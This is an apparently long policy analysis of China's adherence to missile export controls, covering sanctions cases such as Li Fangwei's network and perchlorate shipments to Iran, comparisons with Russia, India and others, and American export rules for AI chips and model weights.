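Salisbury and Jones also sorted the sanctioned entities by ownership, which is more useful than the totals. In the 1990s the United States sanctioned both state and private firms. From 2002 sanctions on state-owned enterprises declined, reaching almost zero between 2009 and 2014, while those on private firms showed no similar decline. If Washington had lost interest, sanctions on both groups should have fallen together. American officials may have found private firms easier to punish, since penalising a large state company does more diplomatic damage. But in May 2015 Thomas Countryman, then an assistant secretary of state, told the Senate that China's state-owned enterprises were "out of the business" of supplying North Korea and Iran.

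One cause was the growth of the private economy. Between 1998 and 2010 the number of state-owned and state-controlled enterprises fell from 64,700 to 20,300, while private industrial firms grew from 10,700 to 272,300. Thousands of small suppliers began selling goods that only state factories had once made. This explains why private sellers appeared more often, but not why the state arms exporters nearly vanished from the sanctions lists, since those companies stayed in business and only a handful of firms have ever had the right to export arms.

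Chinese state companies had a lot to lose in the American market. NORINCO, an arms manufacturer that Washington sanctioned repeatedly, estimated that the sanctions had cost it $200 million up to 2006. The United States lifted them in 2007, and in 2009 the company's American sales reached almost $70 million, including solar garden lanterns. Compliance staff at other state companies said that American sanctions had first interested their firms in setting up systems to check their own exports. NORINCO's executives also said they wanted to repair the company's image.

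The Chinese government could also pressure these companies, because the Communist Party appoints their top executives. But sales staff did not always go along with orders from above. A NORINCO employee who handled business with Iran was angry at losing his bonuses and made trouble until senior managers stepped in.

Demand probably changed too. A country that has learned to build its own missiles needs steel, fuel and test equipment more than finished weapons. Recent sanctions on suppliers to Iran and Pakistan fit this, since they mostly concern materials, components and machinery. If demand did change, part of the fall in complete missile sales came from the customers' progress, which earlier Chinese help sped up, and that part is weak evidence of Chinese restraint.

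### Li Fangwei and his front companies

American officials pursued Li Fangwei, a businessman from the port city of Dalian, harder than any other dealer. Li, also known as Karl Lee, ran a trading company named LIMMT. According to *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023), LIMMT supplied Iran's missile programme from 2006 until at least 2014 with gyroscopes, accelerometers, graphite cylinders, very strong steel and high-grade aluminium alloy. The gyroscopes and accelerometers help guide a missile, and the materials go into its body and engine.

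The Treasury blacklisted LIMMT in 2006 and Li in April 2009. The Manhattan district attorney announced a 118-count indictment on the day Li was blacklisted. Criminal Law Library Blog's *New York District Attorney Morgenthau Announces 118 Count Indictment* reproduces the announcement, which lists seven aliases for Li, including Sunny Bai and David Li. The charges concerned New York banks because Li's customers paid in dollars, and dollar transfers between foreign banks usually pass through American accounts.

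Li kept trading by opening new companies and letting old ones lapse after each round of sanctions. In April 2014 the Justice Department announced charges against him of sanctions evasion, money laundering and fraud, alleging that his front companies had made more than 165 dollar transactions worth over $8.5 million since 2006. Prosecutors could not reach his money in China, but US law let them take an equal sum from his Chinese banks' accounts at US banks, and they seized about $6.9 million. The Treasury blacklisted eight more of his front companies, the Commerce Department restricted exports to nine of his Chinese suppliers, and the State Department offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. Li has never stood trial in the United States, so the charges have not been proven in court.

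Beijing objected to the penalties. A foreign ministry spokesman said in 2014 that the sanctions would harm cooperation against proliferation.

Chinese officials could not claim that they were unable to find Li. The weaknesses that Medeiros and Lieggi described were largely in detection, but Washington had publicly named LIMMT in 2006, and prosecutors later noted that many of the front companies used LIMMT's address or one close to it. In *Karl Lee, where is he now* (2018), Daniel Liu, a research assistant at King's College London, found that Li was still active and that relatives ran some of the firms. He relied on Chinese court records, company registers and trade data, which a Chinese ministry could also have searched.

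At least some of the goods were on China's control list. According to the Justice Department, Li sold Iran metals that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) controls. China had copied the group's dual-use list in full in 1998 and joined the group in 2004, so those metals needed a Chinese licence. Either the trade ministry approved the sales, which seems unlikely, or Li shipped without a licence for years.

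China may eventually have acted against Li. A German documentary released in 2023 offered circumstantial evidence that the police arrested him in 2019. A neighbour in Dalian said he was in jail, his older brother could not reach him, and an edit to the Chinese-language Wikipedia saying he had been imprisoned disappeared after half an hour. Beijing has not confirmed any of this. If it did imprison him, it punished the country's best-known missile dealer without publicly warning others.

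His network seems to have outlived the supposed arrest. In 2023 American prosecutors charged an associate, Xiangjiang Qiao, with using one of Li's companies, Sinotech Dalian, to supply Iran with isostatic graphite between 2019 and 2022. This dense graphite withstands great heat, so missile makers use it in rocket nozzles and the tips of re-entry vehicles. Krzyzaniak found that the company's website offered graphite that exceeded the MTCR's control thresholds. The film crew found the factory rusting and deserted in August 2021, but company records, a satellite image and Li's younger brother, who owns 76 per cent of the firm, all indicated that it was still in business.

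The Qiao case shows that Li's associates were willing to sell, but it does not prove that the graphite reached a missile. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Xiangjiang Qiao* (2023) describes the beneficiary as "a purported Iranian entity", and the two known payments were a few thousand dollars each. Cheng (2024), in *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program*, considers the buyers "undoubtedly" Iranian military organisations, though she acknowledges that the indictment does not name the end users.

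### A chemical one step from the list

In January 2025 two Iranian cargo ships, the *Golbon* and the *Jairan*, were in China to collect more than 1,000 tons of sodium perchlorate. *Ships Carrying Missile Propellant Ingredients Set to Sail From China to Iran* (Sevastopulo and Hille, 2025), in the Financial Times, reported that Western security officials expected the cargo to go to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who run the country's missile force.

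Sodium perchlorate is the usual starting material for ammonium perchlorate, the rocket-fuel salt that the MTCR Annex controls. Manufacturers react it with an ammonium salt in water and crystallise out the product. In theory, 1,000 tons of sodium perchlorate yields about 960 tons of ammonium perchlorate, enough for nearly 1,400 tons of a fuel that is 70 per cent ammonium perchlorate. Officials quoted in Ynet's *Powering Iran's war machine* estimated that this cargo would in practice be enough for about 260 short-range missiles.

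Sodium perchlorate is not on the Annex, according to The Jerusalem Post. *Ships in China Loaded With Missile Fuel Ingredients Prepare to Set Sail* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, described it as a controlled chemical. FDD probably confused it with ammonium perchlorate, which is the controlled salt according to the Financial Times report.

Whether China's own list covered sodium perchlorate is harder to determine. The 2002 missile list covers fine-grained ammonium perchlorate, and the 2024 unified list mainly carried over older controls, so Chinese exporters probably needed no ordinary licence for the sodium salt. The foreign ministry did not clarify this. According to Iran International, it later told CNN that it was not familiar with the situation and that China had "consistently implemented export controls on dual-use items".

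Even if the chemical was on no list, China had the legal means to stop its export. China's 2020 export control law has a catch-all provision for weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, which applies when the exporter knows of the risk or when officials point it out. A single notice from the trade ministry to the sellers would have brought the sales under the provision. A Chinese exporter might have argued that Iran's missiles carry conventional warheads and that perchlorates have civilian uses. These arguments would have given officials reason to hesitate, but the ministry could still have asked questions.

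Beijing had time to make inquiries before the *Jairan* sailed. Newspapers named the two ships on 22 January 2025, and China's foreign ministry answered questions about them the next day. According to VOA (2025), the *Jairan* left China weeks later. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Steps Up Imports of Chinese Rocket Fuel Material* (2025) traced 58 containers on the two ships from Shanghai to the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, where the cargo arrived between mid-February and late March. In 2003, by contrast, Chinese agencies stopped a chemical on its way to North Korea after American intelligence told Beijing about it.

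Willkie's *OFAC designates procurement network members for obtaining chemicals for the IRGC* (2025) records that on 29 April the US Treasury sanctioned six entities and six people in Iran and China over sodium perchlorate and another fuel ingredient. In June an Iranian company was reported to have ordered ammonium perchlorate, the listed chemical itself, from a Hong Kong firm called Lion Commodities Holdings. FDD's *Iran Purchases Missile Fuel Materials From China* (2025) puts the order at thousands of tons, enough for an estimated 800 missiles. China's foreign ministry denied knowing of the contract. The order does not show that the chemical was delivered, and because Hong Kong runs its own export control system, the case tests the mainland's list only if the chemical came from a mainland factory.

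Shipments of sodium perchlorate to Iran continued. Sharifi's *Sanctions Gray Area Helping Iran To Replenish Missile Stockpile* cites Western intelligence reports of about 2,000 more tons from late September 2025. UN sanctions on Iran came back into force that month, after France, Germany and Britain accused it of breaking the 2015 nuclear agreement. The Saudi Gazette explains that the UN documents do not name sodium perchlorate but require states to keep from Iran any material that could contribute to a nuclear weapons delivery system. China opposed the return of the sanctions and has since argued that the underlying resolution expired in October 2025, so it does not accept this duty.

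In the first weeks of the 2026 war, more ships left the Chinese port of Gaolan, in Zhuhai. Iran Watch (2026) summarises a Telegraph report that four Iranian vessels believed to carry the chemical had reached Iran by early April and a fifth was close. Reporters inferred the cargo from the ships' movements, their ownership and the chemical terminals at the port, and no outsider has published an inspection of the containers.

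Even if China had copied the Annex word for word, the sodium perchlorate would still have left Shanghai legally unless an official invoked the catch-all. Adding the chemical to the list would help, but producers make it from sodium chlorate, which the paper industry uses in bulk for bleaching. At some point along that chain, listing the material would burden more ordinary trade than any government would accept, and control then depends on officials willing to act on what they know about the buyer. MTCR members face the same limit, but the regime's guidelines commit them to a catch-all, and a member that ignored a warning like the one of January 2025 would have to explain itself to its partners.

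### Nuclear exports after China joined

Because China got into the NSG but not the MTCR, its record offers a rough comparison between membership and outside adherence.

| | Nuclear | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| Status since 2004 | Member of the NSG | Outside the MTCR |
| Match of the control list, as of 2005 | Almost exact | Close, with gaps |
| Government transfers to weapons programmes | Ended, by American accounts | Sales of complete systems ended, by American accounts |
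| Trade by Chinese firms | Continues | Continues, with many more published cases |
| Main dispute over government conduct | Reactors for Pakistan | Failure to stop known dealers |

The strongest evidence for membership is how few nuclear cases there are. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found no sign in open sources that China had directly helped Iran's nuclear weapons programme in the past two decades. The Congressional Research Service's main list includes eight sanctions announcements from 2023 to 2025. Seven concern missiles, and the eighth, in March 2025, placed restrictions on a Chinese company for contributing to Pakistan's uninspected nuclear activities.

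Membership is only one possible reason for the gap. China already had stronger reasons to restrain nuclear exports than missile exports, because of its treaty duties and its own security worries. Membership also probably did not have a large effect, because China made its nuclear pledge in 1996 and issued its regulations in 1997, years before it joined. Missile sales by the state fell over roughly the same period, without membership.

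China's reactor sales to Pakistan are the clearest test of whether the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules constrained it after it joined. China has taken on five reactor projects at Chashma, although Pakistan does not accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, which the group requires of buyers. The United States accepts the first two, which China had contracted for before it joined, but argues that the other three break China's commitments. When it joined, China gave up its looser rule of requiring inspection only at the facility it supplied. By the American reading, it then kept selling to Pakistan, its closest partner, as before.

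Salisbury and Jones point out that the later sales could be a response to India. The NSG's members had exempted India from the same inspection rule to allow a nuclear agreement with the United States, and China could fairly ask why Pakistan's rival deserved special treatment. However, the group approved India's exemption by consensus, and the later Chashma reactors had no such approval. Because the NSG decides by consensus, the other members could not penalise China through the group. They could only protest, which they could also have done if China had never joined.

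Membership did give them a precise rule to protest about. With missiles, American officials have had only the pledge of 2000 to argue from.

Other nuclear questions remain unresolved. Journalists have reported that China is helping Saudi Arabia build facilities that might produce uranium. When senators asked about this in September 2020, a State Department official declined to answer because the information was classified.

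Li Fangwei's metal sales count against the view that joining the MTCR would have ended China's missile trade. The metals were on the NSG's control list, and China was an NSG member for most of the years in which he sold them. MTCR membership would have given Chinese officials other members' notices of refused sales, but Washington had been publicly naming Li since 2006.

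## How have other outsiders fared?

Israel, Russia and South Africa, like China, promised in the early 1990s to follow the MTCR's guidelines without joining it. India and Kazakhstan made the same promise later. Other states have copied the European Union (EU) dual-use list, which combines the lists of all four regimes.

| State | What it adopted as an outsider | What it stood to gain | Admitted to the MTCR? | What is known of its conduct |
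|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Pledge to follow the guidelines, early 1990s | Commercial satellite launches, membership | 1995 | Cut back a rocket-engine deal with India; Russian firms later supplied Iran |
| South Africa | The same pledge | Membership | 1995 | Gave up its own large-rocket programme |
| Israel | The same pledge, with MTCR-type controls | Good standing in Washington | No | American officials were satisfied in 2002; little public evidence |
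| India | Pledge in 2005 to follow the guidelines | Nuclear cooperation, American support for membership | 2016 | Washington had sanctioned Indian entities before the pledge |
| Kazakhstan | Formal adherence, 2017–19 | Technical briefings, hope of membership | No | Washington has called its controls weak |
| Adopters of the EU list | All four regimes' lists at once | Help with controls, possible membership | Mostly not | Little published |
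| China, for comparison | Pledges from 1992, its own list in 2002 | Sanctions waivers, satellite launches | No | State sales of complete missiles ended; firms still sell parts |

### A rocket engine for India

Russia inherited a 1991 Soviet contract to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, along with the technology to build them. India wanted the engines for the upper stage of the GSLV, a rocket that can put a 2,000 kg satellite into orbit about 36,000 km up, according to Alberque and Wright.

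Russia argued that the sale was civilian, and it had a good technical case, because liquid hydrogen boils away too quickly to be a good fuel for a missile that has to stand ready to fire. But the MTCR's strong presumption of denial covers civilian sales too. The engine produced about 70 kilonewtons of thrust for roughly twelve minutes, a total impulse of about 50 million newton-seconds, which is some 45 times the Category I threshold.

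In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on the Russian seller, Glavkosmos, and on India's space agency. Russia backed down in July 1993, agreeing to deliver finished engines but keep the technology. It soon gained a deal that let its rockets launch American satellites commercially, and it joined the MTCR in 1995. India did not fly the GSLV successfully with a cryogenic engine of its own until 2014.

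The pledge alone had not stopped the sale. Russia changed course when it faced a penalty and could see a reward, and even then it exported complete engines despite the presumption of denial. China's bargains with Washington over satellite launches followed a similar pattern, but Russia rewrote an existing contract. *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2002) records that Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, complained in 2002 that China insisted on exempting contracts older than its November 2000 pledge.

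China's 2002 list would not have covered the Russian engine sold by itself, because the engine's fuel was not storable and its thrust was below 90 kilonewtons.

Doubts about Russia persisted after it joined the regime. American intelligence reports listed Russia with China and North Korea as key suppliers of weapons technology, and Kan cites one finding that entities from all three countries were still sending Iran "crucial" missile equipment in the first half of 2001. Russia had by then been a member for about six years, but had adopted a catch-all control only in 1999. In October 2000 Congress passed a law requiring the president to certify each year that no Russian company working with American firms on missile-related technology under US licences had appeared in official reports on transfers to Iran.

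These are American assessments, and they do not establish that Moscow approved the shipments. But they weaken the idea that Chinese firms kept selling because China was outside the regime, since firms from a member state were selling to the same customer.

South Africa had less to give up when it joined because it had already abandoned its work on large rockets. Its missile programme was one of those that had alarmed the MTCR's founders. Brockmann and colleagues see the two admissions of 1995 as a sign that the regime could attract states from the former Eastern Bloc and the Non-Aligned Movement, which had opposed it. China applied nine years later, when the members were admitting far fewer states.

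### Israel, India and Kazakhstan

BXA's *Missile Technology* (2002), a chapter of an annual report by the US Commerce Department's export licensing office, names Israel and Romania as countries that had announced unilateral adherence to the regime's guidelines. It credits Israel with following them and applying similar controls. It does not name China as an adherent, although China had made its first pledge ten years earlier, and lists it among possible missile suppliers outside the regime.

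The office also listed China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia as the countries whose entities Washington had sanctioned over missile technology. Israel's absence could reflect good conduct or Washington's reluctance to punish a close partner, and there is too little independent evidence to tell which. Israel has never sent the letter that would make it a formal adherent, though MTCR delegations visited it several times between 2015 and 2020.

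India joined the MTCR eleven years after promising to adhere to it unilaterally. The regime's members welcomed that promise in September 2005, according to NTI, and President Obama backed India's membership in November 2010. Italy vetoed the application in October 2015 because India had arrested two Italian servicemen, a dispute unrelated to missiles. The two countries later reached an arrangement, and India joined in June 2016.

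The United States began to treat India better before India had promised anything. In March 2000 the Commerce Department stopped routinely refusing licences for ordinary unlisted goods bound for blacklisted Indian and Pakistani organisations, and adopted a presumption of approval. In October 2001, three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, it published a rule lifting missile sanctions on both countries. Pakistan received the same relief, so India's later alignment with the MTCR cannot explain it. Washington eased its controls because it wanted better relations with both governments.

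Kazakhstan declared membership a foreign policy priority in 2009 and later became a formal adherent, the fullest commitment a non-member can make. NTI dates its adherence to October 2017, while Brockmann and colleagues date it to 2018–19. The United States objected to membership for both Kazakhstan and China, citing weak controls on missile-related exports. Russia supported both countries in 2008, arguing that the regime should admit states with significant missile technology.

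The evidence for the American objection comes from leaked diplomatic cables from 2008 and 2009, well before Kazakhstan sent its letter. It is not known whether adherence changed the American position, but it has not produced a consensus to admit Kazakhstan.

### Resolution 1540 and the common template

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, mainly out of concern that terrorists might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It requires every state to maintain effective controls on exports of related materials, including those for missiles that could carry such weapons, so even states that have never built a missile need a licensing system for missile parts.

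The resolution contains no control list and names no supplier regime, but a footnote defines the materials it covers as those covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or included on national control lists. The most detailed lists belonged to the regimes. A small trade ministry could hardly write its own parameters for gyroscopes and propellant mixers, but it could freely copy the MTCR Annex. From 2006 the MTCR's members also asked the regime's chair to keep in contact with the UN committee that oversees the resolution.

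Copying the EU's dual-use list saves even more work. A ministry that adopts it also gets the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use entries, which China left out in 2002. Brockmann and colleagues report that a growing number of states have adopted versions of the EU list and voluntarily follow the MTCR's guidelines. They think Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates might win admission more easily than the current applicants. The hard part for a trading hub is inspecting goods that pass through its ports on their way elsewhere, and adopting the list doesn't show that it carries out those inspections.

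The resolution also made export controls less controversial, because a UN body had now endorsed them. That partly met China's old complaint that the regimes had no international mandate, but the dispute continued. China later sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution criticising the effect of export controls on peaceful uses of technology.

Resolution 1540 has required states to have export controls since 2004, so a list adopted after that year is weaker evidence of a government's intentions than one adopted before. China published its missile list in 2002, when no rule of international law required one. The resolution still leaves each state free to decide which foreign governments may buy what. It does not contain the MTCR's strong presumption of denial, so a state can meet the duty to have controls and still license the export of a large missile.

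### What American law means by an "MTCR adherent"

American sanctions law defines an adherent separately from the MTCR's list of formal adherents. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority relating to MTCR adherents*, the term covers both countries that participate in the regime and countries that control MTCR goods to its standards under "an international understanding to which the United States is a party".

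An outsider can therefore qualify. But the law requires an understanding with the United States, so on a plain reading, a unilateral letter to the regime's point of contact in Paris would not be enough. The country must also actually control the goods.

The status matters because it can remove penalties. The U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* requires the president, unless he grants a waiver, to sanction a foreign firm that knowingly exports MTCR goods that help a non-adherent acquire or build missiles. For Category II goods, the firm loses missile-related US government contracts and export licences for two years. For Category I goods, it loses all US government contracts and all licences for military items for at least two years. If the sale substantially helped the missile programme, the United States also bans imports of the firm's products.

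These sanctions do not apply to a sale that an adherent's own laws authorise, unless the seller obtained the approval by fraud. They also do not apply to sales to buyers in adherent countries, or to a firm whose government is already taking enforcement action that the US government considers thorough. An adherent can therefore protect its companies by licensing their exports, or by prosecuting them when they break its rules.

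Under the licensing exemption, a government could sign an understanding and then approve the sales that Washington wanted to stop. In 1999 Congress tightened the definition of an adherent for understandings concluded after 1 January 2000. An outsider must now either specifically promise not to export MTCR goods that contribute to missiles in non-adherent countries, or agree that the United States may still impose sanctions over such exports. Members qualify as adherents by participating, so the change made joining more valuable relative to following from outside.

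Washington does not appear to have ever treated China as an adherent. It sanctioned Chinese entities under this law in 1991 and 1993, and imposed missile sanctions again in 2001. Those sanctions are inconclusive evidence, because the exemption protects only exports that an adherent's laws authorise, and China had no missile export law before August 2002. The State Department's argument in 2000 that China had accepted the guidelines but not the Annex is better evidence. If that was right, China was not controlling the listed goods to the regime's standards.

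In its defence authorisation act for the 2000 fiscal year, Congress opposed Chinese membership unless China met certain conditions, and required a report on China's adherence. Another provision requires the president to explain to Congress any American action that makes a country an adherent. The intelligence services must then report any credible evidence that the country made sanctionable missile transfers in the previous two years. For China in the 1990s, that report would have had to address evidence of transfers to Pakistan and Iran.

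The law was harsher on China than on Russia in another way. For countries with non-market economies, it treats all of a government's missile work, and its activities affecting electronics, space systems and military aircraft, as a single "person". One state company's sale could therefore bring penalties on several industries, which gave Beijing a particular reason to seek waivers. The provision did not apply to Russia because Congress exempted former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance.

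India's pledge did not earn it adherent status either. In the U.S. Code's *MTCR adherent status* (2006), part of the law on nuclear cooperation with India, Congress declared that India was not an adherent for the purposes of missile sanctions. Congress kept the power to penalise Indian firms even while the United States was helping India.

### Easier licences and the hope of admission

Following the rules does not exempt a country's buyers from American licensing. In 2002 the United States required a licence to export listed dual-use missile goods to any country except Canada, so exports to Britain and France, which had helped to found the regime, needed one too. A country's membership and good conduct can at most improve its buyers' chances of getting a licence.

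It is difficult to say how much an outsider would gain by adopting the guidelines, because licensing totals don't show it. In the 2001 fiscal year, BXA received 1,140 applications for missile-related exports worth $1.7 billion. It approved 925, refused 61, returned 125 without a decision and had 29 still pending. BXA said there were few refusals partly because many approved exports went to countries of little concern, such as MTCR members. Exporters also tended not to apply once officials had told them informally that they would be refused.

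Admission is a larger reward but an unreliable one, as Italy's veto of India showed. Since 2004, Russia has kept at least nine EU states out of the MTCR by refusing to approve them. EU law requires these states to apply the combined list anyway. They follow it closely with almost no prospect of admission, so close alignment does not require a credible prospect of joining.

### What separates close followers from loose ones

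Friendly relations with the members seem to matter most, partly because friendly countries lose less by following the rules. EU states and the United States usually agree on which buyers are dangerous. China and Russia had valuable relationships with customers that Washington wanted to cut off. Refusing Pakistan a missile part meant that China lost some influence over a close partner as well as the sale.

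Friendship with the United States also affects the evidence, because much of what is known about these states' conduct comes from American officials, who decide whom to sanction and whom to praise. If those officials were more forgiving of Israel than of China, the gap between the two countries' records would look larger than it was.

A credible reward helps explain when governments made concessions. Russia gave up the engine technology while launch contracts and membership were within reach, and India aligned its controls while it had American support. China had much less to hope for after its application failed in 2004. But Kazakhstan formally adhered despite known opposition to its membership, and law can take the place of a reward, as it did in the EU states.

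Promises to control exports are easier to keep for countries with few exports to lose. Estonia and Latvia gave up hardly any missile business when they became formal adherents, and South Africa had already abandoned its large rockets. Israel is the main exception among the countries that follow the rules closely, because it has a substantial missile industry.

There are too few cases to separate these influences. The friendly states tended to have better prospects of admission and less troublesome customers, and each government dealt with Washington at a different time. Russia is the most useful comparison for China because it was also a large supplier with customers the United States distrusted. Russia had a firm prospect of admission and got in, yet Russian firms were still helping Iran's missile programme eight years after Moscow backed down over the engines.

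## Which of an allied AI consortium's controls could an outsider copy?

As of December 2026, no allied AI consortium was publicly known to have its own control list. The nearest arrangement is Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. It has signatories and a declaration but no control list like the MTCR Annex. An outsider who wanted to copy allied AI controls would therefore mostly be following American export rules, which Washington sets alone and changes often.

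### Pax Silica and the plans for something stronger

Seven countries founded Pax Silica: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (Kertai, 2026). The one-page *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages them to work together on advanced AI models, computing, chips, minerals and energy. It also recognises the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which leaves each government with its own export rules. The declaration is not a binding treaty, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, and the MTCR's guidelines are not binding either. Unlike the MTCR, however, Pax Silica has no list and no rule for deciding on licences.

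The United States and nine other participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026 (reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). It defines sensitive technologies as goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer to "hostile actors" would confer a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. It also plans five working groups, including one on security. A working group could eventually write a control list, but a customs officer could not use the definition alone to decide whether to stop a crate of chips.

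The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers see a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, but the insiders get little protection from American controls. One day after the declaration was signed, the Commerce Department filed a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, a founding member, because buyers there might divert them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, except for certain pre-approved entities, and that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for its "authorized" status. Both countries had signed the declaration.

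Other writers have proposed closer arrangements, which differ in what an outsider could copy. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. A country treated as an adversary would have nothing to copy, because the plan would only restrict its access to these goods.

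The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, also from 2024, contains more that an outsider could copy. Members would regulate their own developers of the most advanced AI, share the benefits with other countries, and coordinate so that non-members could not undercut them. An outsider could write similar regulations for its own developers without joining. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, goes furthest. It proposes a single secure institution for building advanced AI, with member states enforcing a moratorium on all other advanced development. A government following that plan from outside would have to stop its own companies' most ambitious work, and the supplier regimes never asked anything comparable of China.

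### One chip against the thresholds

The American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a chip for AI data centres, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. It does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The measure resembles the "inherent capability" test that China accepted for missiles in 1994, because a manufacturer cannot get under the threshold by quoting performance in a more convenient form.

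American rules issued in October 2023 set the main threshold for AI chips at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and a lower one of 1,600 for chips that pack their computing power into a small area. The H200's TPP is more than three times the main threshold, so a seller needs a licence to send it to China. Until January 2026, American officials reviewed such requests with a presumption of denial, much like the MTCR's rule for large missiles.

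That month the Commerce Department's export licensing office relaxed the policy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now judge requests to ship a chip from the United States to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's bandwidth is about 4,800, so it qualifies. The seller must also meet several conditions:

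- It may ship no more than half as many units to China and Macau as it ships to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' performance.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and limit who can use the chips remotely.

The thresholds appear to follow a decision about particular products. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900 by the same arithmetic, just under the limit. According to JD Supra, President Trump had announced the previous month that he would allow sales of both chips in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. Nvidia's next generation of data-centre chips has a TPP of about 36,000 or more, and officials still apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for those.

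The United States also controls the machines that make chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024) extended American licensing to some equipment made abroad with American technology. It exempted exports from a list of partner countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which license such equipment under their own laws. These governments can thus run their own controls on tools and avoid the American ones.

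### Renting the same chip

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that from 2023 to 2026 Chinese firms could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but apparently could use them by renting time in data centres abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, partly to serve Chinese customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. At 15,800 TPP per H200, it equals about 760 chips, close to the 750 in a TechCrunch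 estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule also applies to data-centre operators that did not import the chips. It exempts computing for recommender systems, such as those that rank products for online shoppers. An operator already serving Chinese firms above the limit has 90 days to obtain a licence.

American lawyers dispute parts of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and that Congress has not passed a bill to extend the bureau's authority to remote access. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already restricted some of this trade, a position that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "significant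 but contestable". A foreign ministry that had copied the earlier guidance would have left rented computing uncontrolled and, by the bureau's current account, misread the rules.

### One model against the thresholds

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled weights for the first time. The new list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models, which developers keep private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, officials chose training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's capability.

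Meta's Llama 3.1, published in 2024, shows how the threshold would have worked. Its largest version has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the weights. The total is about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

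If Meta had trained the same model on three times as much text, its training compute would have reached 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Meta could still have exported the weights without a licence, because it published them and the rule exempted open-weight models. If Meta had kept them private, it would have needed an export licence, and officials would have reviewed its application with a presumption of denial (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*).

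Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two cases in which that licence was not needed. Companies from the United States and certain allies could send weights to most countries under an exception, but not to any country under an arms embargo. A closed model needed no licence if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, however much compute was used to train it.

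That second exemption meant that outsiders could change the American threshold. If a Chinese company had published the strongest open-weight model in the world, every weaker closed model in the United States would have dropped off the control list. The exemption made sense, since there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is free. But if a consortium adopted such a rule, an outsider's release could narrow its controls without any decision by its members, whereas an MTCR member's obligations stay the same when an outsider sells a better missile.

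The rule never took effect in practice. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration's head of export controls told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule of November 2026 then formally removed the allied exception and 4E091, the entry for model weights in American export rules. It also replaced the worldwide chip licence with the narrower controls on certain countries and data centres.

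The limits on rented computing are in one way stricter than the rule they replaced. A company that rented 760 H200s, the most it could use at a single data centre without a licence, could perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take more than four years at full speed, and perhaps ten in practice, because training runs use well under half of a chip's peak speed. Calculating in 8-bit numbers could halve the time. But 760 chips are plenty for running a finished model, and the company could rent from several unlinked data centres.

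### Security and testing

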